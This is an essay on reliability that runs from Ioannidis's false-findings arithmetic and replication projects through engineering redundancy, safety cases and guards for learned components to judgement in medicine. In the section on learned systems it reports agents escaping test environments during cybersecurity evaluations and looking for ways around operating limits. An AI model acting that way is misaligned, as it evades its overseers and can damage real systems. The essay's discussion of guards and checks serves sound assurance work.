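In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, John Ioannidis (2005) showed that the share of positive findings that are true depends on how many of the hypotheses scientists test are true in the first place. A 5 per cent significance threshold therefore doesn't mean that 95 per cent of positive findings are true.

Let R be the number of true hypotheses in a field for every false one. Let α be the chance that a study gives a positive result when the hypothesis is false, and β the chance that it misses a true one. The chance of detecting a true one, 1 − β, is called the study's power. For each false hypothesis, then, the field gets α false positives on average, and from the R true hypotheses it gets (1 − β)R true positives. The share of positive findings that are true, which Ioannidis calls the positive predictive value or PPV, is therefore:

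PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

This is the truth-ratio of testing hypotheses and keeping those that pass. The same calculation applies when a checker accepts or rejects a language model's answers.

Suppose a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so R is 0.1. The threshold is 5 per cent throughout.

| What the field counts as a finding | True positives | False positives | Share true |
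|---|---|---|---|
| One positive study, 80% power | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| One positive study, 20% power | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| A positive study and one successful independent replication, both at 80% power | 64 | 2.5 | 96% |
| One positive study, 80% power, with 10% bias | 82 | 145 | 36% |
| At least one positive study from ten teams, 80% power | 100 | 401 | 20% |

Low power makes findings less trustworthy because it reduces the number of true positives but not the number of false positives. In the row on bias, one in ten of the analyses that should have been negative becomes a positive finding, perhaps because of selective reporting. The last row describes a popular topic on which ten teams test each hypothesis and people notice only the successes. Each additional team gives a false hypothesis another chance to pass.

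Replication has the opposite effect because a hypothesis must pass two studies. Only 5 per cent of the 50 false positives pass the second study, compared with 80 per cent of the 80 true positives.

The formula is simple arithmetic, but the conclusion in Ioannidis's title depends on the values he assumed for R, power and bias. With his values, a finding from a good, adequately powered randomised trial is true about 85 per cent of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working. For a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, the figure is about 20 per cent.

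Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suppose, but called Ioannidis's proof partly circular. They argued that his model weakens the evidence from any study so much that few kinds of research could have produced findings with a 50 per cent probability of being true. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his estimates of this probability ranged from 0.1 to 85 per cent, and that most research other than large randomised trials would probably stay below 50 per cent even without bias. OKO.press, in *Czy naukowcy się mylą?*, reports a much lower error rate, a 2014 estimate that about 14 per cent of findings in medicine are false.

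The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines. A drug that lowers blood pressure by half a unit has an effect, but one too small to matter to a patient.

Mayo's more basic objection is that the proportion of true hypotheses in a field doesn't measure how well anyone has tested a particular one. She accepts this kind of calculation for screening luggage, but not for judging a particular hypothesis. It is also unclear which field a hypothesis belongs to. A new drug could be grouped with all new drugs, or with the few that are closely related to drugs that work. This is the generality problem again. The formula is a good guide to how far to trust a literature, but it is less useful for judging a single result in it.

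### What happened when scientists repeated the studies

In a passage that Mayo quotes, Ronald Fisher, who founded modern significance testing, says that scientists have demonstrated a phenomenon when they know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to show it. He never thought that one significant result was enough. By his standard, many published findings do badly. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

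Psychology became the best-known case of failed replication in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large on average.

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields such as economics, education, psychology and sociology. The teams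 used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The samples were large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as the one first reported.

About half of the papers (49 per cent) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the same direction as the original. Another 10 per cent gave a significant result in the opposite direction, and the rest showed no significant effect. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was to be expected, because the project repeated only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to get a positive result.

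The success rate of replications depends on how success is defined, so the failures don't show that half of the findings are false. When Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, the rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) used simulations to show that one original study and one replication of typical size often don't contain enough information to tell whether a finding replicated. He also combined each original study with its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, 59 to 81 per cent of the pairs showed significant evidence of some effect, although the estimated effects were much closer to the smaller ones in the replications. If those corrections work, the original researchers overestimated real effects more often than they reported effects that didn't exist.

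Other recent projects have reanalysed the original data. *No single recipe for research?*, from the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), describes one in which 457 analysts re-examined the data from 100 studies, choosing their own methods. About 74 per cent of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but all five analysts of a study agreed with its conclusion in only 34 per cent of cases. So a finding can depend on a choice of method that most readers would never notice.

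A simpler check is to repeat the same analysis on the same data and see whether it gives the published numbers. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried this with 64 articles published in one psychology journal in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce the results in 58 per cent of cases when they started from the authors' final dataset, but in only 28 per cent when they started from the raw data. This was mainly because they couldn't reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude. These articles are much newer than the ones in SCORE, so at least this problem persists.

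### Why a second method helps

Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can also succeed because it shares a weakness with the original study, such as a faulty measure, and so produces the same misleading result.

In the table's row with 10 per cent bias, 36 per cent of positive findings are true. Suppose the bias comes from a faulty measure that makes one in ten hypotheses look true whether they are or not. If a second team repeats every positive study with the same measure, the faulty results all come out positive again, and the share of true findings rises only to about 40 per cent. If the second team uses a method without that fault, with the same power and threshold, the share rises to about 90 per cent.

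Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in the 1910s by watching tiny drops of oil move through air. His calculation used a slightly wrong figure for how strongly air resists motion, which made his value for the charge about 0.6 per cent too low. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same figure would have got the same error, however careful they were. Physicists discovered the error only after others worked out the charge by another method, using X-rays and crystals, and got a different value.

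The more independent two methods are, the stronger the evidence when they agree. If the X-ray calculation had used the same figure for air, the two values could have agreed and both been wrong. Scientists can check only for the shared assumptions that they know about.

### Reliable for what?

Some writers on science begin with reliability rather than truth. In *Reliable Knowledge* (1978), the physicist John Ziman attributed the reliability of science to the way scientists work together. They state their findings clearly enough for others to agree or object, and what survives the criticism becomes a consensus. On his account, scientific knowledge is about as reliable as this process of criticism, which works better in physics than in the study of society.

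In *The Tangle of Science*, Cartwright, Hardie, Montuschi and colleagues (2022) move the focus further from truth by asking philosophers to explain the reliability of everything science produces, including instruments, measures, models and procedures as well as claims. A thermometer can be good or bad at a job, though it is neither true nor false. They argue that no general method explains why these products work, and neither does rigour or objectivity. Each product depends on a "tangle" of other work, such as the experiments, definitions and practical know-how that support its use in certain conditions.

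In a later paper, *Reliability Trumps Truth*, Cartwright (2024) argues that "reliable" is also a more useful word than "true" because it makes people ask what a claim is reliable for. One of her examples is a trial of a reading programme called Abracadabra. Pupils on the programme did better than a comparison group, and the researchers credited the programme. But the result depended on what the comparison group was being taught. A school that already has a much stronger reading programme could accept the result as true, adopt Abracadabra and see no benefit. Cartwright thinks scientific claims need something like the instructions on a packet, such as the warning not to use Newton's mechanics at speeds near that of light.

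Cartwright's examples show that a true claim can be a bad guide to action if people forget where it came from, but they don't show that we can do without truth. For simplicity, she treats every use of a claim as an inference, and a reliable inference is one that usually leads to true conclusions. She accepts in *Why Trust Science?* that caring about reliability doesn't exclude caring about truth. *The Tangle of Science* surprisingly doesn't discuss the replication problem. A school can't safely use even a carefully labelled result if the effect would vanish when someone repeated the trial.

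It can also be hard to specify what something must be reliable for. In 1963 a huge landslide fell into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in the Italian Alps. The dam held, but a wave went over the top and destroyed the town below. According to Cartwright, the engineers had studied whether the dam would stand, and seem to have assumed that people would be safe if it did. They had also relied on a general principle that flaws in limestone are visible on the surface, although local people knew of large landslides further up the valley. Patton notes in a review of *The Tangle of Science* that such omissions are usually clear only in retrospect. This is true in general, but the engineers at Vajont could have asked local people about landslides.

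### Bold guesses and strict tests

Karl Popper would have objected to making reliability the aim of science, if that means preferring theories that are likely to be true, because a theory can easily be true if it says little. He wanted scientists to propose bold conjectures, which rule out a lot and so are usually wrong, and then try hard to refute them. His favourite example was Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend starlight by about twice as much as Newton's physics suggested. Astronomers' measurements during the eclipse of 1919 could have refuted the prediction, but they favoured Einstein.

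Popper calls a test severe if the predicted result would be unlikely without the theory, given everything else that scientists accept. Mayo bases severity on how often a test procedure would go wrong, and she presents her work as completing an idea that Popper never fully worked out. Both care about how hard the test was to pass, and neither requires a conjecture to be probable before anyone tests it.

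Ioannidis's formula can quantify this. Suppose a bold field tests only one true hypothesis for every 100 false ones, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent threshold. After one positive study, a hypothesis has about a 14 per cent chance of being true. After two independent successes the chance is 72 per cent, and after three it is 98 per cent. A cautious field that tests ten true hypotheses for every false one would be right 91 per cent of the time without doing any experiments, but it would probably discover very little. Popper would have rejected this use of the formula, because he thought passing tests showed only that a theory had survived so far, not that it was probable.

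Conjectures can be unreliable without doing any harm, as long as people test them before relying on them, so it is wrong to call reliability the foundation of science in their case. The claim is much closer to the truth for instruments and tests, because an unreliable test can't correct an unreliable guess. But even instruments and tests are open to doubt. Popper compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, where the builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being. Physicists relied on Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air in this way for years before they had to replace it.

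On Popper's view, passing tests shows only that a theory has survived so far, so it is hard to see why anyone should rely on it tomorrow. A physicist can accept this and keep testing, but people who live below a dam need some assurance that the dam will hold next winter, in their valley, and that they will be safe if it does.

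## How engineers build reliable systems and show that they are reliable

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will work for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers can't promise that a dam will never fail, but they can estimate its reliability and give evidence for the estimate. Building a reliable dam is different from showing that it is reliable, because a dam may be safe for a century before anyone has enough evidence to show it.

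The simplest estimate assumes that a working part is as likely to fail in one hour as in any other, whatever its age. If λ (lambda) is the failure rate per hour, the probability that the part runs for t hours without failing is:

R(t) = exp(−λt)

Suppose a type of pump fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so its failure rate λ is 0.0001 per hour. A pump then has a 90 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, but only a 37 per cent chance of reaching the average life of 10,000 hours.

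Real failure rates often change with age. New pumps fail because of manufacturing faults and old ones because of wear, so engineers often draw the failure rate as a "bathtub" curve, high at both ends. Li and colleagues warn against treating this curve as a law of nature, because it comes from pooled field data and its shape depends on the mix of failure types.

Software doesn't wear out, but its failures can seem random because they depend on the input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, therefore apply the same formula to it. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability p, its chance of failing at least once in t hours is:

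1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

The failure rate is therefore Kp, which depends on the inputs as well as the program. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

### Parts in series

A system is "in series" if it needs all its parts to work. If the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs, a rule that Li and colleagues trace to Lusser's work on missiles. If each of twenty independent steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all twenty succeed only 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). At 95 per cent each, the figure is 36 per cent. For all twenty to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each must succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time.

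This is the same arithmetic as in Goldman's footnote about errors accumulating over ten steps of reasoning. It gives a first estimate for an AI agent with twenty things to do, but it assumes that nobody, including the agent, notices and corrects mistakes.

### Spares, votes and common causes

Engineers can make a system more reliable than its parts by adding spares. Suppose three independent units do the same calculation, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and the system uses the majority answer. It is right if all three units are right or if exactly two are:

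0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If each of the three units fails with probability p, the voting system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 10 per cent, the system fails 2.8 per cent of the time. The gain is far larger with more reliable units. Butler and Finelli calculate that three units that each fail once in a million times would fail as a system about three times in a trillion. If each unit is wrong more than half the time, voting makes the system less reliable than a single unit.

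Redundancy depends on the units failing independently. In a common-cause failure, several units fail together for one reason, such as a flood that reaches all three pumps. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triple system.

Suppose that all three units fail together 3 per cent of the time, and that each still fails 10 per cent of the time overall. In the other 97 per cent of cases, each unit then fails independently with probability 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2 per cent. The voting system fails with probability

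0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.072² − 2 × 0.072³) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 per cent. Tests of one unit at a time would not reveal the difference, because each unit has the same failure rate as before. Adding more units doesn't help much either:

| Units voting | System fails, if units are independent | System fails, with a 3% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |

A system can also treat disagreement between its programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the signals red. Stopping the trains is safer than acting on a wrong answer, but it happens whenever either program fails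 alone. Like voting, comparing outputs gives no protection if both programs make the same mistake.

### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

The component that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann (1952) studied machines made entirely of imperfect parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which he presented in lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. Gács (1986) describes his model as one in which every component has some constant probability of failure. Von Neumann concluded that enough redundancy can bring the machine's probability of error as close to zero as the designer likes, as Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*.

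His method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal, and treats the signal as right if a large majority of them are right. After each operation, a layer of voting parts cleans up the bundle. Each part takes three wires at random and outputs the majority value. If a share x of the wires is wrong and each voting part errs with probability ε, the share that is wrong after the vote is:

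ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

With ε at 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the wires wrong, one layer reduces the share of wrong wires to 3.7 per cent and a second reduces it to 1.4 per cent. With ε at 20 per cent, the same two layers increase the share to 22 and then 27 per cent, and further layers move it towards 50 per cent, where the bundle carries no information. The turning point is at an ε of one in six.

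So the parts can only be somewhat unreliable. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains. The parts in von Neumann's model also fail at random and independently of each other. If the designer has specified the wrong calculation, every wire in the bundle carries the wrong result even if no part fails.

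### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers hoped to deal with design mistakes by having several teams write the same program separately and then taking a vote on the programs' outputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates this proposal to 1978 and reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program.

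Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind it in a 1986 paper. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all the programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

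Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, we would expect about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Each shared fault examined at that stage appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same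 mistakes as others.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail together even without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard input, and that none fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but in this example they do so once in 10,000.

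Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. They concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Later experiments support this. According to Littlewood and Strigini, separately written versions do better than a single one, but by much less than independence would imply. An engineer who multiplies the versions' failure rates will therefore overstate how safe the system is.

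### Why testing can't show very high reliability

It might seem simpler to test the complete system and not worry about why its parts fail. This works for modest targets. Suppose that a system passes n trials without a failure. The 95 per cent upper bound on its failure probability is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

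After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim a failure probability below about 1 per cent. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation, using Butler and Finelli's exponential formula. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion hours, the engineer needs about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

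Aircraft makers have to meet a target of this size. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, though it formally excludes software faults. They calculate that if a system only just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the target isn't excessive.

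According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. They would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving even odds that it will run for a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a long failure-free record from before the repair doesn't fully apply after it.

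Engineers also cannot escape the problem by testing three versions separately and assuming that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But suppose that they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers would probably not see a single joint failure in a 100-year test, and they might conclude that the versions were independent when the system was hundreds of times less reliable than they thought.

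### What engineers add to testing

Some systems have still been extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which contained complex software and reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from using many copies of the switches for many years. Testing before they went into service could not have shown that they would be this reliable.

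Confidence in a new design has to come partly from how it is designed and operated. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, with the causes, the warning signs and what would limit the damage. They also build in margins, for example by designing a bridge to carry twice its expected load, and set operating limits, such as a maximum weight for lorries crossing it. They favour simple designs and small modifications of existing ones, and they collect reports of failures so that the next design can avoid them. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that designers must plan for the analysis from the start, by using few interacting parts and keeping their interactions simple.

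Margins work because bridges behave continuously, meaning a slightly heavier load has a slightly larger effect. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often doesn't behave this way. A program that handles 40 names correctly may crash on an empty list, and there is no simple scale of stress on which to leave a margin.

A good record with earlier products is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all of n projects, and an observer who had no opinion about it beforehand. They put the probability that it will succeed on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92 per cent, and the figure applies only if the new project resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the proof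 may contain an error and the specification may describe the world wrongly.

Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the wider term "assurance case". A safety case for automatic emergency braking might claim that the system prevents forward collisions on highways at speeds below 80 miles per hour. It would support this with narrower claims that the radar detects a stopped car in time, that the computer then applies the brakes, and that the brakes work on a wet road, each backed by test results or calculations. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of the system in general.

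The weakness of a safety case is usually something it leaves out. At Vajont, an argument that the dam would stand could have been correct and still have missed the landslide that sent a wave over it. Littlewood and Strigini add that combining several pieces of moderate evidence doesn't produce overwhelming evidence. In one example, an engineer wants to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but has time to test it for only 1,000 hours, so the engineer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

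### Designs that work before anyone can explain them

Engineers don't always need a theory of why a design works. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti made this point with a case study of aircraft propellers in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. Early in the twentieth century, no theory could tell designers which propeller would be best for a given aircraft, so William Durand and Everett Lesley made sets of model propellers at Stanford and tested them in a wind tunnel. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how they systematically varied the features that defined the shape of the blades, along with air speed and rotation speed. Designers could use the results to choose a propeller without a complete theory of how air flows over it.

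The tests relied partly on theory, because Durand and Lesley needed scaling rules to apply results from a small model to a full-sized propeller. They checked this scaling in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* by comparing wind-tunnel results with those of five full-sized propellers on a real aircraft.

Vincenti considered this a kind of knowledge in its own right. According to the Society for the History of Technology, he made the same claim about the Britannia Bridge in Wales, whose builders learned things about metal structures that were later useful for all-metal aircraft. Engineers also judge theories by how useful they are in design. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) describes experiments that test how well a theory will work as a tool.

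His examples support the view that a design can be reliable, and that engineers can have good reason to rely on it, before anyone can explain it. This does not necessarily excuse people who use language models without understanding them. A propeller's performance changes gradually with its shape, so a designer could safely estimate how a shape between two tested ones would perform, but a language model's answer can change from right to wrong when a user rewords the question.

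### Which assumptions fail for learned systems

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can give strong assurance for learned components. In the critical-systems tradition they describe, the people who build and assess a system must understand almost completely how it works and what could go wrong. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and tests can cover only a small part of the situations it will face. Bloomfield and Rushby also claim, much more contentiously, that language models have no model of the world. Their argument about assurance doesn't depend on that claim, because even if a network represented the world accurately, engineers would still lack assurance if they had no way to check.

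Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more hopeful. They think the established methods still provide a usable foundation if engineers change some of the assumptions. One is that the system under test stays the same. An AI system may get a new model, prompt, tool or collection of documents while it is in service. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about the old configuration may then no longer be valid, so engineers have to repeat the affected tests. If an update could affect any answer, none of the earlier tests count towards n in the 3/n rule, and engineers have to start again from zero.

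As with the 27 student programs, it isn't safe to assume that agents fail independently, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Operating limits are also harder to enforce, because an agent may look for ways around them. Pan and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of agents that got out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues therefore want a separate mechanism, which the agent can't change, to check each action before it takes effect.

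Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that follows from an invalid chain of reasoning as a failure of reasoning, much as Goldman denied that Nelson's muddled thinking justified his mathematical belief. They count it as a success if a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and gives no answer. This is sensible up to a point, but a system that never answered would have a perfect record, so a useful report would also have to give the rate of abstention.

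Incident reports are of limited use unless people also record how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's cars drove much further. Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo. Leaving autonomous mode isn't a crash, so these figures don't show which cars were safer. For language-model agents, Pan and colleagues found no field records that link failures to hours of work or numbers of actions. Most of the evidence comes from simulated tasks or faults that researchers inserted, so nobody can yet use it to estimate a failure rate in real use.

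Engineers can still put a learned component inside a system and limit the harm it does. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a guard, a simple device built by traditional methods that overrides the learned component when it is about to do something dangerous. Emergency braking can do this for a self-driving car. If the car misclassifies a solid obstacle as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the guard can brake without identifying the object. But it may also brake for a real cardboard box and cause a rear-end collision, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose an intermediate system that would change lanes earlier so that the guard intervenes less often.

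A hospital could guard a language model's answers about paracetamol in a similar way, with a program that blocks any daily dose above 4 grams and is short enough for engineers to check every line. The program would stop an occasional answer of 6 grams from reaching the ward, but it would not stop an answer of 4 grams for a patient who needs less.

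## Knowing facts and exercising judgement

A program that blocks paracetamol doses above 4 grams applies one rule to every patient, so someone still has to judge which patients should have less. Davis, who writes about professional ethics, calls judgement central to engineering, medicine and the sciences, and discusses the case of someone who knows what engineers know but lacks engineering judgement. A language model could likewise have every fact in the textbook but be unable to use them well.

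### Why rules are not enough

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for separating judgement from knowledge of rules. He described judgement as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. Kant argued that teaching someone a second rule about when to apply the first cannot supply this ability, because applying the second rule also takes judgement, as would applying any further rule. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can exercise but nobody can teach.

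A doctor prescribing paracetamol for a man in pain knows that the usual limit is 4 grams a day and that adults who weigh less than 50 kilograms may need less. This patient weighs 52 kilograms, but he has hardly eaten for a week and he drinks heavily, both of which can make paracetamol more dangerous to the liver. The hospital could add a rule about food and alcohol, but someone would have to decide how little food is too little and whether to believe what the patient says about his drinking. Even with more detailed rules, which may well help, the doctor still has to judge whether this patient is an exception.

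Kant mentions physicians, judges and statesmen who know enough rules to teach their subject but blunder when they apply them. He thought they either lack the talent for judgement or haven't had enough practice with examples and real cases. He believed that examples sharpen judgement, although people who rely on them may understand the rules less exactly.

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used a similar regress to attack a broader theory, that an action is intelligent only because the person doing it also considers propositions, such as instructions for doing it well. In a 1949 version of the argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle objects that people can consider propositions intelligently or stupidly too. If doing so intelligently always required considering something else first, nobody could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting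 Automatically*, makes the same point with an instruction manual. You can't follow the manual unless you know how to use a screwdriver, and if every skill needed its own manual, you would need an infinite series of them.

Ryle concluded that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that he used "knowing that" to mean consulting recipes or other instructions to guide an action, and "knowing how" to mean the ability to act intelligently without consulting them.

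Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued in response that knowing how is one kind of knowing that. On their account, a nurse who knows how to give an injection knows that some particular method is a way for her to give one. She must also think of that method practically, as something to do, since reading a description wouldn't be enough. They answer the regress by pointing out that people can use a fact without first thinking about it, as they usually do with the fact that turning a knob opens a door. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that they had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. A common objection is that thinking of an action "practically" may just be another name for being able to do it.

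This dispute matters less for judgement than it might seem, because both sides accept that people can act on what they know without consulting instructions for each step. The regress shows that applying a rule can't always mean consulting another rule, but it doesn't show that machines can't apply rules. A thermostat turns on the heating at 18 degrees without consulting a further rule, because its maker built it to react that way. A language model can likewise give different answers for different patients without looking up a written rule. Developers train it on examples, which is roughly how Kant thought people improve their judgement. We need experiments to find out how well that training has worked.

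### Knowing when you are likely to be right

After settling on a dose, the doctor has to decide whether to trust her own answer or ask a specialist. Ernest Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015) makes this kind of decision central to judgement. A quiz contestant who is unsure still tries to answer correctly, but she is only guessing. To judge, in Sosa's sense, she must aim to be right through competence rather than luck, and affirm the answer only when she can competently assess that she will be right.

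Sosa uses the example of an eye test. As the letters get smaller, the person reading them thinks she has started to guess, but her answers are still right nearly every time. She can't tell that her eyesight is still reliable, so on Sosa's account she is no longer judging what the letters are.

A person can be good at applying knowledge but bad at assessing their own competence, or the other way round. Suppose two doctors each see 100 unusual patients. Dr Adams would choose the right dose for 90 of them and never asks for help, so ten get the wrong dose. Dr Brown would be right about only 80, but she refers 25 patients to a specialist, including 18 of the 20 she would have got wrong. She treats the other 75 herself and makes two mistakes. Adams would score higher on an exam, but patients are better off with Brown as long as the specialist has time to see 25 more people.

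Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, sets a higher standard for judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that early AI failed because programmers assumed the world comes neatly divided into objects and concepts. Machine learning has done better by picking up large numbers of weak patterns in data. In Smith's view, though, both kinds of system only do what he calls reckoning, which means manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is really that way. Judgement requires a system to distinguish things from its representations of them, and what is possible from what isn't, and to care about the difference because something is at stake. A reckoning system might calculate the right dose for a patient without caring whether the patient exists.

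Smith's account helps explain why people check their answers. A doctor who cares what happens to the patient has a reason to repeat an old blood test. But caring about the outcome is a very demanding standard, and plenty of human decisions don't meet it. A tired doctor who copies the standard dose onto a chart is arguably reckoning too. Smith also gives no clear way to tell which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning. If a machine made fewer serious mistakes than the doctor, most patients would probably prefer the machine, whether or not it cared about them.

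Test scores can show whether a model applies knowledge well and whether it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. They can't show whether Smith is right, because his claim is about what produces the answers.

### Agreement with experts

These abilities are hard to test because a question whose answer follows from a rule only checks whether the candidate knows the rule. Medical schools have a partial solution called the script concordance test. Each question describes a patient, gives a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a piece of information. The candidate rates how the new information changes the likelihood that the diagnosis or treatment is right, usually from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

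A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and candidates get credit according to how many of the panel agree with them. For example, if six of ten doctors choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, a candidate typically gets a full point for +1, half a point for +2, a sixth of a point for 0, and nothing for any other answer.

McCoy and colleagues gave this kind of test to language models in a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. They used 750 questions from ten international datasets covering several medical specialties, according to the PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The models often did worse than senior residents, who are doctors in the later years of specialist training, and AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the researchers blamed overconfidence. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language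 Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a chain of thought before it answers, did worse than the company's older GPT-4o, although o1-preview had done better on other medical tests.

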